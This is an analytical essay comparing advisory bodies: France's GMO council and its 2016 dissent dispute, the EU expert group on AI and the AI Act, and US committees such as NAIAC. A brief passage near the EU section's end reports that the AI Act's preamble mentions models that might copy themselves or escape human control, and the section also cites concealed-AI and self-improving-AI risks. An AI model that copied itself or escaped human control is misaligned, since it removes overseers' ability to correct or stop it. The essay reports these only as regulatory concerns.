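A law of June 2008 created the Haut Conseil des biotechnologies, which environmental and small farmers' groups had demanded. According to the council's last annual report, *Rapport d'activité 2020-2021*, the scientific committee had up to 40 recognised experts in fields such as genetics, toxicology and ecology. The economic, ethical and social committee had 26 members at first and 33 from 2015. Most represented environmental and consumer groups, rival farmers' unions, employees, and the food and seed industries.

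When someone applied to grow or import a GM plant, the scientific committee assessed the risks to health and the environment. The social committee added recommendations on economic, ethical and social questions. The council's president gave both texts to the ministers, who did not have to follow either. An amendment put to the National Assembly defined the council's opinion as the two texts together, so in principle neither committee could speak for the whole council.

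The scientists alone handled some matters, including the use of GMOs in closed laboratories and factories, which accounted for more than 3,000 of the council's first 3,130 files. Inf'OGM, a campaigning news site, pointed out that the law also required ministers to consult only the scientists about distances between GM and other crops. That question had divided Britain's commission because it was partly about whose farming should have priority.

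The split prevented lobbyists from outvoting biologists on questions of biology, and organisations did not have to present themselves as scientific experts. But the social committee had to base its work on a scientific text that its members had not helped to write. If that text did not explain how the scientists disagreed, the social committee could not take the disagreement into account.

### The first walkout

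Supporters of GM crops were the first to leave. In 2012 five of the social committee's 26 members resigned, including the main farmers' union, FNSEA, and representatives of the food and seed industries. FNSEA complained that some members dogmatically rejected the principle of growing GM crops alongside non-GM crops. The council continued without the five until its first term ended in 2014.

*OGM : le HCB est mort, vive le HCB !* (Verriere, 2015) describes the hard bargaining that brought them back. They reportedly refused to accept Frédéric Jacquemart, an open opponent of GMOs, as president of the social committee. The government enlarged that committee and gave each committee two vice-presidents instead of one. Christine Noiville, the council's new president, said this would bring more points of view into the Bureau, the small group that ran the council. Jacquemart, a former vice-president,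 replied that a critic there would now face six other people instead of four.

The social committee elected one vice-president from each side of the GMO debate, Patrick de Kochko of a peasant seed network and Jean-Christophe Gouache of the seed company Limagrain. Both vice-presidents of the scientific committee had signed a petition to lift the French moratorium on a GM maize. That committee's president, Jean-Christophe Pagès, said he had never felt either for or against GMOs, but environmental groups had asked for somebody more impartial.

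### The missing dissent

The 2016 dispute was about new techniques, such as CRISPR, that change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. The European Union had to decide whether its GMO law covered the resulting plants. If it did not, they would be exempt from the law's requirements for risk assessment, tracing and labelling. A working group of the scientific committee had been studying the question since 2013.

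Yves Bertheau, a committee member from the national agricultural research institute, thought the group's draft was badly written and wrong. His *Notes circonstanciée quant au fonctionnement du Comité scientifique du HCB* (2016) reproduces the emails he sent, so readers can follow the quarrel almost day by day.

- **11 December 2015:** Members received the draft on a Friday, five days before their meeting. Bertheau replied that both its form and its substance needed a complete revision.
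- **16 December:** The committee discussed the draft for five hours. The agenda described it as a note from the working group and did not mention adopting an opinion.
- **5 January 2016:** The secretariat cancelled the next meeting, planned for 21 January, because there was no file to examine.
- **17 January:** Bertheau sent the committee a written dissent and asked it to print the text with the note.
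- **20 January:** Noiville and Pagès told him that the rules did not allow this.
- **3 February:** He resigned. The next day the council published notes from both committees. A footnote said that Bertheau had dissented but did not explain why.

The scientists argued in their note that a new plant should not automatically need the assessment required for a GMO if ordinary breeding could have produced an indistinguishable one. Bertheau objected that the techniques could also alter DNA in unintended places. Pagès answered that the techniques were improving. Bertheau compared this to letting diesel cars multiply without restriction because engineers were working on cleaner engines. He wanted a ten-year probation during which every product would need a full assessment, whether or not it was legally a GMO. At least one colleague wrote to agree with him and to express regret that the meeting had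 been cancelled.

Eight organisations on the social committee suspended their participation and demanded that the council publish the dissent. The government was already using the note. On 22 February it asked the council for a fuller study, and in late March it told parliament the council's analysis showed that GMO rules should not apply to some of the techniques.

In a resignation letter published by Les Amis de la Terre (2016), de Kochko says that Noiville promised on 23 March to release the dissent before the council's April assembly. Bertheau sent updated comments at her request, but she then raised a procedural objection to them and offered to publish the January text. De Kochko resigned as vice-president on 9 April, and within days seven of the eight organisations left, among them Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth France and the Confédération Paysanne, a union of small farmers. *Nouveaux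 OGM : la note du HCB passée au crible par Yves Bertheau* (Meunier and Bertheau, 2016) explains that Inf'OGM published Bertheau's comments itself on 26 April.

### The defence by the council and the ministers

Noiville cited the council's rules, which required it to publish dissents with its opinions but also required members to discuss them in session first. She said Bertheau had raised some of his points at the December meeting and added others by email afterwards. She saw no censorship, because the note was only a first step and the members would debate all his points in the following months. She urged him to stay at least until that work ended. According to Natura Sciences, she also ordered a review of when and how members should announce and debate their disagreements.

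The rule has a sensible purpose. Colleagues cannot correct claims that a scientist adds after the debate, and readers may give those claims the same weight as ones that were examined. But the committee could have examined Bertheau's new points on 21 January if its secretariat had not cancelled the meeting, and Bertheau had no power to put them on an agenda himself.

The council was also inconsistent about the status of what it had published. It rejected the dissent under the rules for formal opinions, yet called the note a first step when critics complained. *FRANCE – Manœuvres au HCB* (Meunier and Bertheau, 2016) reports that when asked why the note appeared under "opinions" on its website, the council replied that the site had no other suitable section. This account is partisan, since Bertheau co-wrote it, but it quotes the rules and the council's answers at length.

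The environment ministry was conciliatory. In June, answering *Question N° 94999* (Allain, 2016), it told parliament that everyone should be able to see minority views, that the note only opened the debate, and that the dissent "will be published". It also promised that new rules would not become a way around GMO law. In August, answering Bonneton's *Question écrite n° 96069*, it said the resignations showed how divisive the subject was, and supported Noiville's effort to strengthen the council's procedures. These answers were reasonable, but in March the government had treated the same note as settling part of the question.

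### The ombudsman and the revised opinion

On 6 October 2016 the seven organisations complained to the Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, who could make recommendations but not impose them. Noisette (2016), in *FRANCE – OGM : le HCB devant le Défenseur des droits*, reports that they preferred this to a lawsuit because they hoped for a settlement.

They had other grievances besides the missing dissent. The social committee had voted 18 to 6 to examine the new techniques on its own initiative, but Noiville had refused. Three members of the Bureau could have started such an inquiry, but de Kochko was the only critic among its four vice-presidents. The complaint also alleged that Noiville had made a Friends of the Earth representative withdraw as a candidate for vice-president because she had been an activist. The Bureau had translated the scientists' work into English for the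 European institutions but had declined to do the same for the social committee's work.

Noiville replied that the door had always been open, and that both committees and the Bureau had unanimously approved the conclusions of the review of procedures. The unanimity means less because the members most likely to object had left. A representative of the organic farmers' federation, one of the seven, said they had asked to rejoin only the discussions on the new techniques, and Noiville had told them to return to the council first.

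The ombudsman's office aimed to deal with cases in four to eight months, but it does not appear to have published a ruling on this complaint.

The scientific committee revised its work. *Avis sur les nouvelles techniques d'obtention de plantes* (Angevin, Bagnis and colleagues, 2017) drew on four full meetings and included a section on changes in unintended places, which Bertheau said the first draft had left out. The committee noted that conventional methods and nature also produce unwanted mutations. It proposed deciding case by case whether a plant needed a special assessment, whereas Bertheau had wanted a full one for every product. None of the opinion's six annexes is a dissent. Bertheau's replacement had joined the committee 16 days before it adopted the text.

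### How the council ended

The president of the social committee resigned in October 2017, and Noiville followed at the end of the year. The government replaced neither and left the seven organisations' seats empty. Pagès became acting president of the whole council while still leading the scientists. Meunier (2019), in *Haut Conseil des biotechnologies*, reports that the council's opinions since the resignations had not included the social committee's part.

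In October 2019 the government revealed in an annex to the budget that it intended to abolish the council. It did not explain why, but noted that one committee had no president and other posts had long been vacant, which had hampered the council's work. In a written question, *Haut conseil des biotechnologies*, the deputy André Chassaigne passed on the objection that the ministry itself had failed to fill the presidency. The government had commissioned an audit of the council but had not published it.

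The social committee contributed to one more opinion in July 2020, after which the government asked it for nothing. That November, parliament authorised a reorganisation, and the council's activities passed to other institutions at the end of 2021. Meunier (2020), in *Évaluation des OGM*, describes the plan:

| Task | Institution |
|---|---|
| Risks to health and the environment, and socio-economic analysis | Anses, the national health and safety agency |
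| Ethics | National ethics committee |
| Public debate | Economic, Social and Environmental Council |
| GMOs in closed laboratories and factories | Research ministry |

Five of the seven organisations that had resigned protested against the plan. They wanted a more democratic council, and feared that the new arrangement would give them less of a voice and leave nobody to consider the issues together. Organisations can still give evidence, but a witness has less influence than a member who can vote on a recommendation. Anses' *Verbatim du groupe de travail NBT* (2023), for example, records a hearing at which the agency's working group on the new techniques questioned FNSEA.

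### Whether the critics should have stayed

The critics gave up their votes and their access to drafts when they left. Had they stayed, ministers could have said that opponents of GMOs had taken part in advice the critics considered one-sided. This co-optation argument supports leaving if a seat carries no influence.

De Kochko's experience in the Bureau partly fits this argument. He wrote that if he stayed, he would mislead the 19 members who had elected him into thinking he carried any weight there. But his seat did not keep him quiet, and critics could win a vote on the social committee by three to one. In 2012 it was supporters of GM crops who had found that committee intolerable. The critics were weak in the Bureau, which could block a question from being examined even when a majority of the social committee wanted it examined.

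The critics gained most when they threatened to leave. Noiville promised to publish the dissent after the critics suspended their work but before they resigned. The ministry repeated the promise after they resigned, but the critics could not vote on the new procedures or take part in the social committee's further work. By comparison, the supporters who left in 2012 came back to a larger committee under a president they could accept.

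Timing probably explains some of this difference. The council's term ended in 2014, so the government had to make new appointments and could change the seats to suit the people it wanted back. In 2016 the next renewal was more than three years away and ministers already had a scientific note they could use, so a walkout probably put little pressure on them.

The critics won their main victory outside the council. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the new techniques produce GMOs. The Confédération Paysanne and other groups had begun the case in France before the walkout, so they had not needed to resign in order to sue. The victory may not last, because the European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and Inf'OGM reports that the compromise negotiated later left out the European Parliament's demands on tracing and labelling.

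The organisations' resignation was understandable after a broken promise, but it seems to have been the wrong choice. They could have remained suspended, or stayed and objected in public, as a critic on the European Union's expert group on AI later did. Either option would have let them keep their right to vote while making it harder for ministers to claim their support. Their departure did not close the council, but it left the social committee weaker, with fewer members to defend it when the government stopped filling its posts.

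### Whether a right to dissent would have prevented the break

The council's rules already required it to publish dissents. The requirement failed because publication depended on a discussion in session, and the people whose text Bertheau opposed controlled the agenda. Germany's commission on nuclear power, by contrast, printed its dissents in full.

A stronger rule would cover every text that goes to ministers, whatever its title. Members would have a fixed period to submit a dissent after seeing the final version, and the majority could print a reply beside it. This would address Noiville's fair concern about unexamined claims without letting the president reject a dissent.

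Such a rule would probably have kept Bertheau on the committee. He told Noiville and Pagès that he could not accept their offer to call the note a first step unless they included his dissent. The rule might also have prevented the suspension in February, since publishing the dissent was the organisations' immediate demand. By April, however, de Kochko wrote that what the council published no longer mattered, and called for a complete overhaul of how it was run. Publishing the dissent would not have given critics another vote in the Bureau, or made ministers wait for the social committee before taking a position.

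## The European Union's expert group on AI

The European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Its 52 members had to agree first on ethics guidelines and then on policy recommendations. They began with a list of uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but left it out of the guidelines they published in April 2019. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, accused industry of "ethics washing", or using ethical language to delay binding rules. The EU adopted binding rules in its AI Act of 2024, which prohibits some of the uses on the original list.

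### The members and the open forum

In its call for applications, the European Commission planned for up to 30 members, some serving in a personal capacity and others representing a shared interest, but it chose 52. They came from 28 countries, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), an account by the group's coordinator at the Commission.

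In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society. Only four were philosophers. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, also counts the industry's lobbying associations, which brings industry to 26 members, exactly half. The balance hardly changed as members left and the Commission replaced them. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) gives the final membership as 50, with 23 from industry and 17 from universities. The other ten were six members from civil society and four from public authorities.

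Several members had a clear interest or a public position. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl ran Digitaleurope, a lobbying association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Ursula Pachl came from the European consumer organisation BEUC, and Fanny Hidvégi from the digital rights group Access Now. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances research on catastrophic risks from AI. Metzinger officially represented the European University Association.

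The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) record that an official announced the appointment of Pekka Ala-Pietilä as chairman at the first meeting. The members did not elect him, whereas the members of Germany's commission on nuclear power had elected their chairman. Ala-Pietilä sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. Klöver and Fanta point out that SAP also had an employee in the group and was represented a third time through Digitaleurope, while no academic expert on data protection had a seat.

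Anyone else could join the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the group steered. It had 1,000 members by the first meeting and more than 3,500 a year later. Before that meeting, the European Commission (2018) promised to include the Alliance's input in the group's recommendations. The main opportunity to give input came in December 2018, when the group published a draft of its guidelines. More than 500 people commented within six weeks, and the group later explained in writing how it had dealt with their main points.

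The comments improved the text where commenters agreed. For example, many people complained that the draft confused ethical duties with legal ones, so the group appointed a small legal task force to separate them. But Smuha reports that commenters were as divided as the members on the hardest question, whether to warn about artificial general intelligence. On that question, the comments only confirmed a disagreement the group already knew about.

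### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The list of forbidden uses was on the agenda early. At a meeting in Helsinki in October 2018, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, led a session on "Red Lines". They had another three hours in Brussels on 8 November, according to the European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018). Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann had to define what nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They proposed forbidding, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

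A leaked early draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI". *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, quotes the section's description of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft the group published for consultation on 18 December, the section had become "Critical concerns raised by AI", and it opened by acknowledging that the members had not agreed on how far these uses raised concerns.

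The new wording left room for most of the uses. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) says that large-scale scoring of citizens by public authorities endangers freedom "especially" when it violates fundamental rights, and that developers should let people opt out. It says that autonomous weapons raise fundamental ethical concerns and could start an uncontrollable arms race, but that they can also reduce collateral damage, for instance by "saving selectively children". The draft is firmer on concealed AI, saying that people should always know, or be able to find out, whether they are dealing with a machine.

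A final subsection named three long-term possibilities: AI that has subjective experiences, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The draft called these speculative and perhaps very improbable, but argued that the potential harm justified research. The members had not agreed on this part either.

The final guidelines of April 2019 kept the critical concerns only as examples in the last section. They dropped the expressions "red lines" and "non-negotiable" and reduced the subsection on long-term risks to a footnote, according to which some members saw such risks and many others considered them unrealistic.

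The guidelines did keep a conditional prohibition. Under them, if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off between competing principles, the development and use of an AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides. But the organisation building the system decides whether a trade-off is acceptable, so a city that wants to score its residents can persuade itself that it has found one. A list of prohibited uses that named scoring would not leave that decision to the city.

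### Who softened the text

Metzinger and Pachl blamed the industry's representatives. Klöver and Fanta report that, according to Metzinger, many of them pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl named Bonefeld-Dahl, who declined to comment, as the main force behind this. The two insiders' matching accounts are good evidence, though both were on the losing side.

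The long-term risks disappeared for a different reason. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the warnings stayed in. Smuha says that the members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting, and that the division often did not follow the lines between industry, universities and civil society. AI's critics were divided inside the group, much as they are outside it. (Floridi disclosed that Google had funded some of his research, but nothing suggests that this explains his position.)

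The group's rules made it easy to delete text because they required consensus, with a vote only if consensus proved impossible. Smuha defends this because it prevented any group of stakeholders from imposing its views on the others. But consensus favours members who want the text to say less, since anyone who wants a prohibition has to persuade everybody, including opponents who only need to keep objecting. The effect is weaker in a report that makes no recommendations, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, which can describe a disagreement without resolving it. Majority voting might not have saved the red lines either, because companies and their associations held half the seats.

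A minority opinion would have preserved the list of uses that part of the group wanted to forbid. Any member could refuse to sign the guidelines and write a dissent, whereas France's High Council for Biotechnologies had refused to publish one written by a scientist. But all the members signed and nobody wrote a dissent. Metzinger instead published his objections in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, by the day after the guidelines came out. This probably brought them more readers, but it left the official document without the list.

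### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger's article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also rejected their central idea of "trustworthy AI", arguing that only people can deserve trust and that an untrustworthy company with reliable AI will do harm more effectively. He thought the phrase served to develop markets, with ethics as decoration.

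Metzinger's slides define ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He accused companies of using the debate to gain time and of hoping that guidelines would take the place of law. He said that politicians sometimes engage in ethics washing too.

Metzinger was disappointed with the guidelines but still called them the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Metzinger's view that their basis in European fundamental values was excellent, and that only the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Haggstrom, who had helped him with some unsuccessful draft text, shared his disappointment.

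Smuha replied that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so it made little sense to criticise the group for writing them. The guidelines stated that they did not intend to replace or discourage regulation. Many existing EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a pause on new ones. This is a fair defence of the members, but it doesn't settle whether the Commission was right to ask for non-binding guidelines.

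Floridi, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, argued that ethics could help to shape new laws, such as those on facial recognition, and could set higher standards for companies than the law did. He conceded that the guidelines were not very original. But more than 70 sets of principles already existed, and he thought the guidelines were useful because they gave companies one authoritative standard, which would make it harder to choose whichever principles suited them. He also warned that regulation could sometimes be premature or stifle innovation. Companies that wanted to postpone regulation could have made the same argument, but that does not make it wrong.

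There is some direct evidence about delay. A subgroup under Bonefeld-Dahl and Pachl was supposed to discuss regulation, but the group suspended this work in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta thought this suited Digitaleurope well. The policy recommendations, due in May 2019, appeared on 26 June. If the companies were trying to cause delay, they gained about a month at that stage.

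### What came back in the AI Act

The June recommendations were much firmer than the guidelines. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation that members of the group founded, begins with a recommended ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. The group also told governments to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance. It asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the critical concerns, and to consider compulsory traceability, audits and prior oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

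Members who could not agree on red lines in April agreed on a ban in June. One likely reason is that the guidelines covered how companies should behave, while the recommendations covered what governments should do, and most companies lose little if a state may not score its citizens. Access Now complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the group's main aim was to get Europe to use as much AI as possible, but it welcomed the proposed ban and the call for specific criteria for red lines.

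In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on possible regulation. Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, and in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* they asked whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf. But in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which became law in 2024.

| Subject | The group's draft of December 2018 | The AI Act of 2024 |
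|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Endangers freedom; people should be able to opt out | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Identification by face | Raises strong concerns unless the law clearly justifies it | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as a search for an abducted child |
| Concealed AI | People should know or be able to find out | Requires most chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
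| Autonomous weapons | Supports the European Parliament's call for a common binding position | Excludes military uses |
| Conscious AI | Possible long-term risk | Has no rule |
| Self-improving general AI | Possible long-term risk | Requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks |

The link between the group and the Act is clearest in the seven requirements set out in the guidelines: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The preamble to the Act repeats all seven and credits the group. The Act makes several of them compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Providers of these systems must use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security.

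The AI Act weakened other parts of the guidelines. The group meant its seven requirements to apply to every AI system, but the Act's corresponding duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most systems are not high-risk. The Act leaves environmental protection mainly to voluntary codes. Providers must check a high-risk system before they sell it, which resembles the oversight the group wanted, but most may do the check themselves.

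The evidence that the expert group influenced the AI Act's prohibitions is mostly the resemblance between the texts. The ban on scoring follows the June recommendation closely, and the limits on facial recognition cover one of Metzinger's red lines. But many European politicians were already worried about citizen scoring in China and might have banned the practice without any advice. Several other bans owe more to the European Parliament, which added them during the negotiations. These include bans on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet, predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a personality profile, and reading employees' emotions at work.

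Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models after large language models had become widely known. The rules were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal and did not come from the group's published advice. The Act's preamble now mentions models that might copy themselves or escape human control. In 2019 most of the group was prepared to publish only a footnote about such dangers, so the minority has turned out to be the better guide on this subject.

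The charge of ethics washing was therefore partly right. It describes fairly well how the list was dropped from the guidelines, and nobody can rule out that the EU would have legislated sooner without two documents to wait for. But the guidelines supplied much of the vocabulary for regulation, as Smuha and Floridi had predicted, rather than replacing it. Metzinger's view in 2021 was more favourable than the newspaper article suggests. Three months after the Commission proposed the Act, Forschung & Lehre (2021) asked him whether insisting on ethical standards might be the wrong approach, and he answered that the basic European idea was exactly right.

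Metzinger also stayed in the group after attacking its work, unlike the critics who left the French council. No one can tell how much this contributed to the June recommendations, but he kept a say in them, and his public criticism made it hard to claim that all 52 members were happy with the guidelines.

### Stakeholders and experts in separate bodies

The AI Act replaces the single group with two permanent advisory bodies, an advisory forum of stakeholders and a scientific panel of independent experts. The French council is divided in a similar way. The Commission appointed both EU bodies on 1 June 2026, for two-year terms that it can renew once.

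The Commission chose the forum's 174 appointed members from more than 700 applicants in business, universities and civil society, according to FRA (2026), the EU's agency for fundamental rights. The agency is one of five permanent members, along with the EU's cybersecurity agency and three organisations that write technical standards. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and large firms. These criteria are more precise than those for the 2018 group, but they still concern members' interests, not their opinions about AI.

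The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, but has no power over companies. It can write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the Board asks for them, and it must publish an annual report. The Commission must also consult it on the technical standards that companies will use to show that they comply with the Act.

The scientific panel consists of 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. According to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), it deals mainly with general-purpose models, including how to test them, which ones to classify as posing systemic risks, and how national authorities should cooperate. Unlike the 2018 group, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, if it suspects that a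 model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission, which can impose fines, may then demand information from the company or test the model itself. It does not have to act on an alert, so the panel's role is still advisory.

The forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and in April 2026 a group of organisations and researchers complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026) that the Commission had still not announced the members. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* adds that the delay kept stakeholders out of important work in the first half of 2026, including guidelines on prohibited and high-risk systems. The forum held its first meeting online on 19 June, about six weeks before the AI Office and national authorities were to begin enforcing the Act. By late 2026 both bodies had existed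 for only six months, which is too short to judge whether the Commission listens to them.

Separate bodies would have settled only part of the 2019 dispute. Bonefeld-Dahl would have sat on the forum and could not have deleted anything from a text by Metzinger and other independent experts. But Dignum and Floridi would probably have joined Metzinger on the panel, where they could have had the same argument about long-term risks. Separation also makes compromise between interest groups harder. In 2019 a technology lobbyist and a consumer advocate jointly led the work on regulation, which resulted in recommendations that both sides accepted. A forum of 174 people is much less suited to such bargaining, and the scientists on the panel have no employers' or consumers' representatives to bargain with.

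## Advisory bodies on AI in the United States and Canada

A 1972 US law limits how one-sided a federal advisory committee may be, but it has done little to bring critics of AI into the bodies that advise the White House. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created, included a few critics. The task force that took up AI in October 2026 consists mainly of officials. Canada has divided its advisers among several councils.

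### The balance requirement

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees that the president or a federal agency sets up to get advice from people outside the government. Each committee needs a written charter, must normally meet in public, and can only advise unless another law gives it more power. Its membership must also be "fairly balanced" in viewpoints and in relation to "the functions to be performed", according to Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*.

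The mention of functions means that the balance a committee needs depends on its job. In 1983 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to a committee of business executives whom Ronald Reagan had asked to find savings in government. People who depended on federal food programmes had no seat, although the committee might recommend cutting those programmes. The judges accepted that the committee's job was to apply business methods to public spending, which executives were well placed to do.

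A federal district court also rejected a more recent challenge, according to Malone and Malone in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*. In 2021 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency under President Biden dismissed the members of two scientific committees and appointed others. Some of the dismissed advisers, who had served since the first Trump administration, sued on the ground that the new committees were unbalanced. Robert Malone has an interest in the comparison, since he was vice chair of a vaccine panel that lost a similar case in 2026.

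That panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, advises the government on who should get which vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist, dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements. Medical organisations sued, and in March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found they would probably win on the question of balance. According to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026), Murphy wrote that only six of the 15 current members appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended 13 appointments and the votes the panel had taken. Three judges heard the government's appeal on 6 October, according to Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The government's lawyer argued that the order was keeping the panel from meeting at all.

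According to AJMC (2026), Murphy wrote in the preliminary ruling that a committee of non-experts could not represent the balanced points of view "within the relevant scientific community" that the Act requires. On this reading, the panel's main fault was that too few members knew the subject. A government does not have to match every immunologist with an activist who opposes vaccines, which helps protect against false balance.

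It is less useful to someone who wants critics of AI on a committee. A panel of eminent machine learning researchers who all favoured rapid development would have plenty of expertise, so a challenger would have to show that it left out a serious disagreement within the field. That should be possible, because AI experts are divided. But the challenger would also need the right to sue. The medical organisations had that right partly because Kennedy had removed them from the panel's working groups. A group that never had a place might find it harder to show injury.

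The requirement therefore protects better against a purge of members than against a committee whose membership is narrow from the start. The Act was already in force when the US committee on recombinant DNA began as a committee of scientists, and a cabinet secretary had to broaden its membership.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee began work in May 2022 with a duty to advise the president and the White House office for AI. Its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists 23 members. Eleven worked for companies, one ran a software industry association, six came from universities and five came from non-profit organisations.

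The proponents on the committee included its vice chair, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is harder to classify, because Anthropic warns of grave dangers from the kind of model it sells. The critics included Amanda Ballantyne, who directed the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, and Janet Haven, who directed Data & Society, a research group that studies how AI affects people. No member was well known for wanting to stop frontier AI.

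The committee published its first report in May 2023. Haven and some other members added a separate statement, which Data & Society's *Member Perspective* reproduces. They supported many of the recommendations but thought the report avoided the larger question of whose interests should come first. They wanted the committee to base its work on civil and human rights, and to say that Congress needed to pass laws, starting with one on data privacy. They called the main report's reference to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from 2022, "insufficient".

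The signatories also criticized the report for paying little attention to AI in policing and the courts, although Congress had ordered the committee to set up a subgroup on law enforcement, which did not yet exist. They noted that the report proposed no protections for workers hired, monitored and fired by software. They also pointed out that the committee's members held a range of views on how to govern AI, and said the public deserved to see those views and respond.

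This was a polite dissent, but it listed subjects that the agreed text had left out. A critic on a committee with a majority from industry and universities may not be able to change the recommendations, but can at least record what the other members preferred not to discuss. Members of the European Union's expert group had the same opportunity in 2019 and did not use it.

Several of the requests were met within 18 months. The committee held three public meetings in its first year and nearly one a month in its second. In October 2023 it welcomed the members of the law enforcement subcommittee and published advice on a "rights-respecting" approach to managing AI risks. A year later it published proceedings on AI and American workers. The statement may have helped, but the law required the subcommittee, and ChatGPT had increased demand for meetings about AI.

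The subcommittee was a better example of a mixed body than its parent committee. Its ten members included a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, Palantir's head of AI, an executive of the facial recognition company Rank One Computing, and an assistant chief of the Miami police. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive kept by the US standards agency, lists the full committee's later recommendations. The committee advised giving agencies less freedom to leave "sensitive" police uses out of the government's public AI inventory. It also recommended that agencies publish their policies for high-risk systems and report regularly on the use of those systems, and that police test AI tools in the field. This advice is fairly specific for a subject on which the members' employers had opposing interests.

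### What the committee achieved

As evidence of its influence, the committee lists its 2023 recommendations beside matching passages in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

| The committee's advice, May 2023 | The executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer in federal agencies | Required one at each agency |
| Create a council to coordinate policy on new technologies | Created a White House AI Council |
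| Have at least three agencies try out NIST's framework for managing AI risks | Told a range of agencies to adopt the framework |
| Build a national pool of computing power and data for researchers | Launched a pilot |
| Make it easier for foreign AI experts to work in the country | Told the homeland security secretary to modernise the visa routes |

The match is close, but some of these ideas were already under way. NIST had written its framework before the committee endorsed it, and another official task force had drawn up the plan for the research pool. The committee is more likely to have influenced the provision on chief AI officers, since it had described the job in some detail and the order assigned similar duties. None of the five items would have troubled the companies on the committee. Haven and the others wanted a privacy law, but that required Congress, which did not pass one.

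Much of this influence depended on one president's order, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration later told agencies to keep their chief AI officers, however. NIST's archive of the committee's published work, current as of the day after the revocation, contains nothing later than October 2024. Two years later, the White House asked a different group of advisers for a report on AI risk.

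### The White House task force

In October 2026 Trump set up the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists its four leaders, all officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair; the head of the Federal Trade Commission; a defence under secretary; and the government's personnel director. Other members include the vice president, the defence secretary and the treasury secretary. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* mentions two participants from outside the government, the venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

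The balance requirement probably does not apply. The Act exempts committees that consist wholly of federal officials, and since 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington has counted outsiders as members only if they have a vote or a veto. A president can therefore avoid the requirement by appointing only federal officials as members and inviting outsiders to take part without a vote or a veto.

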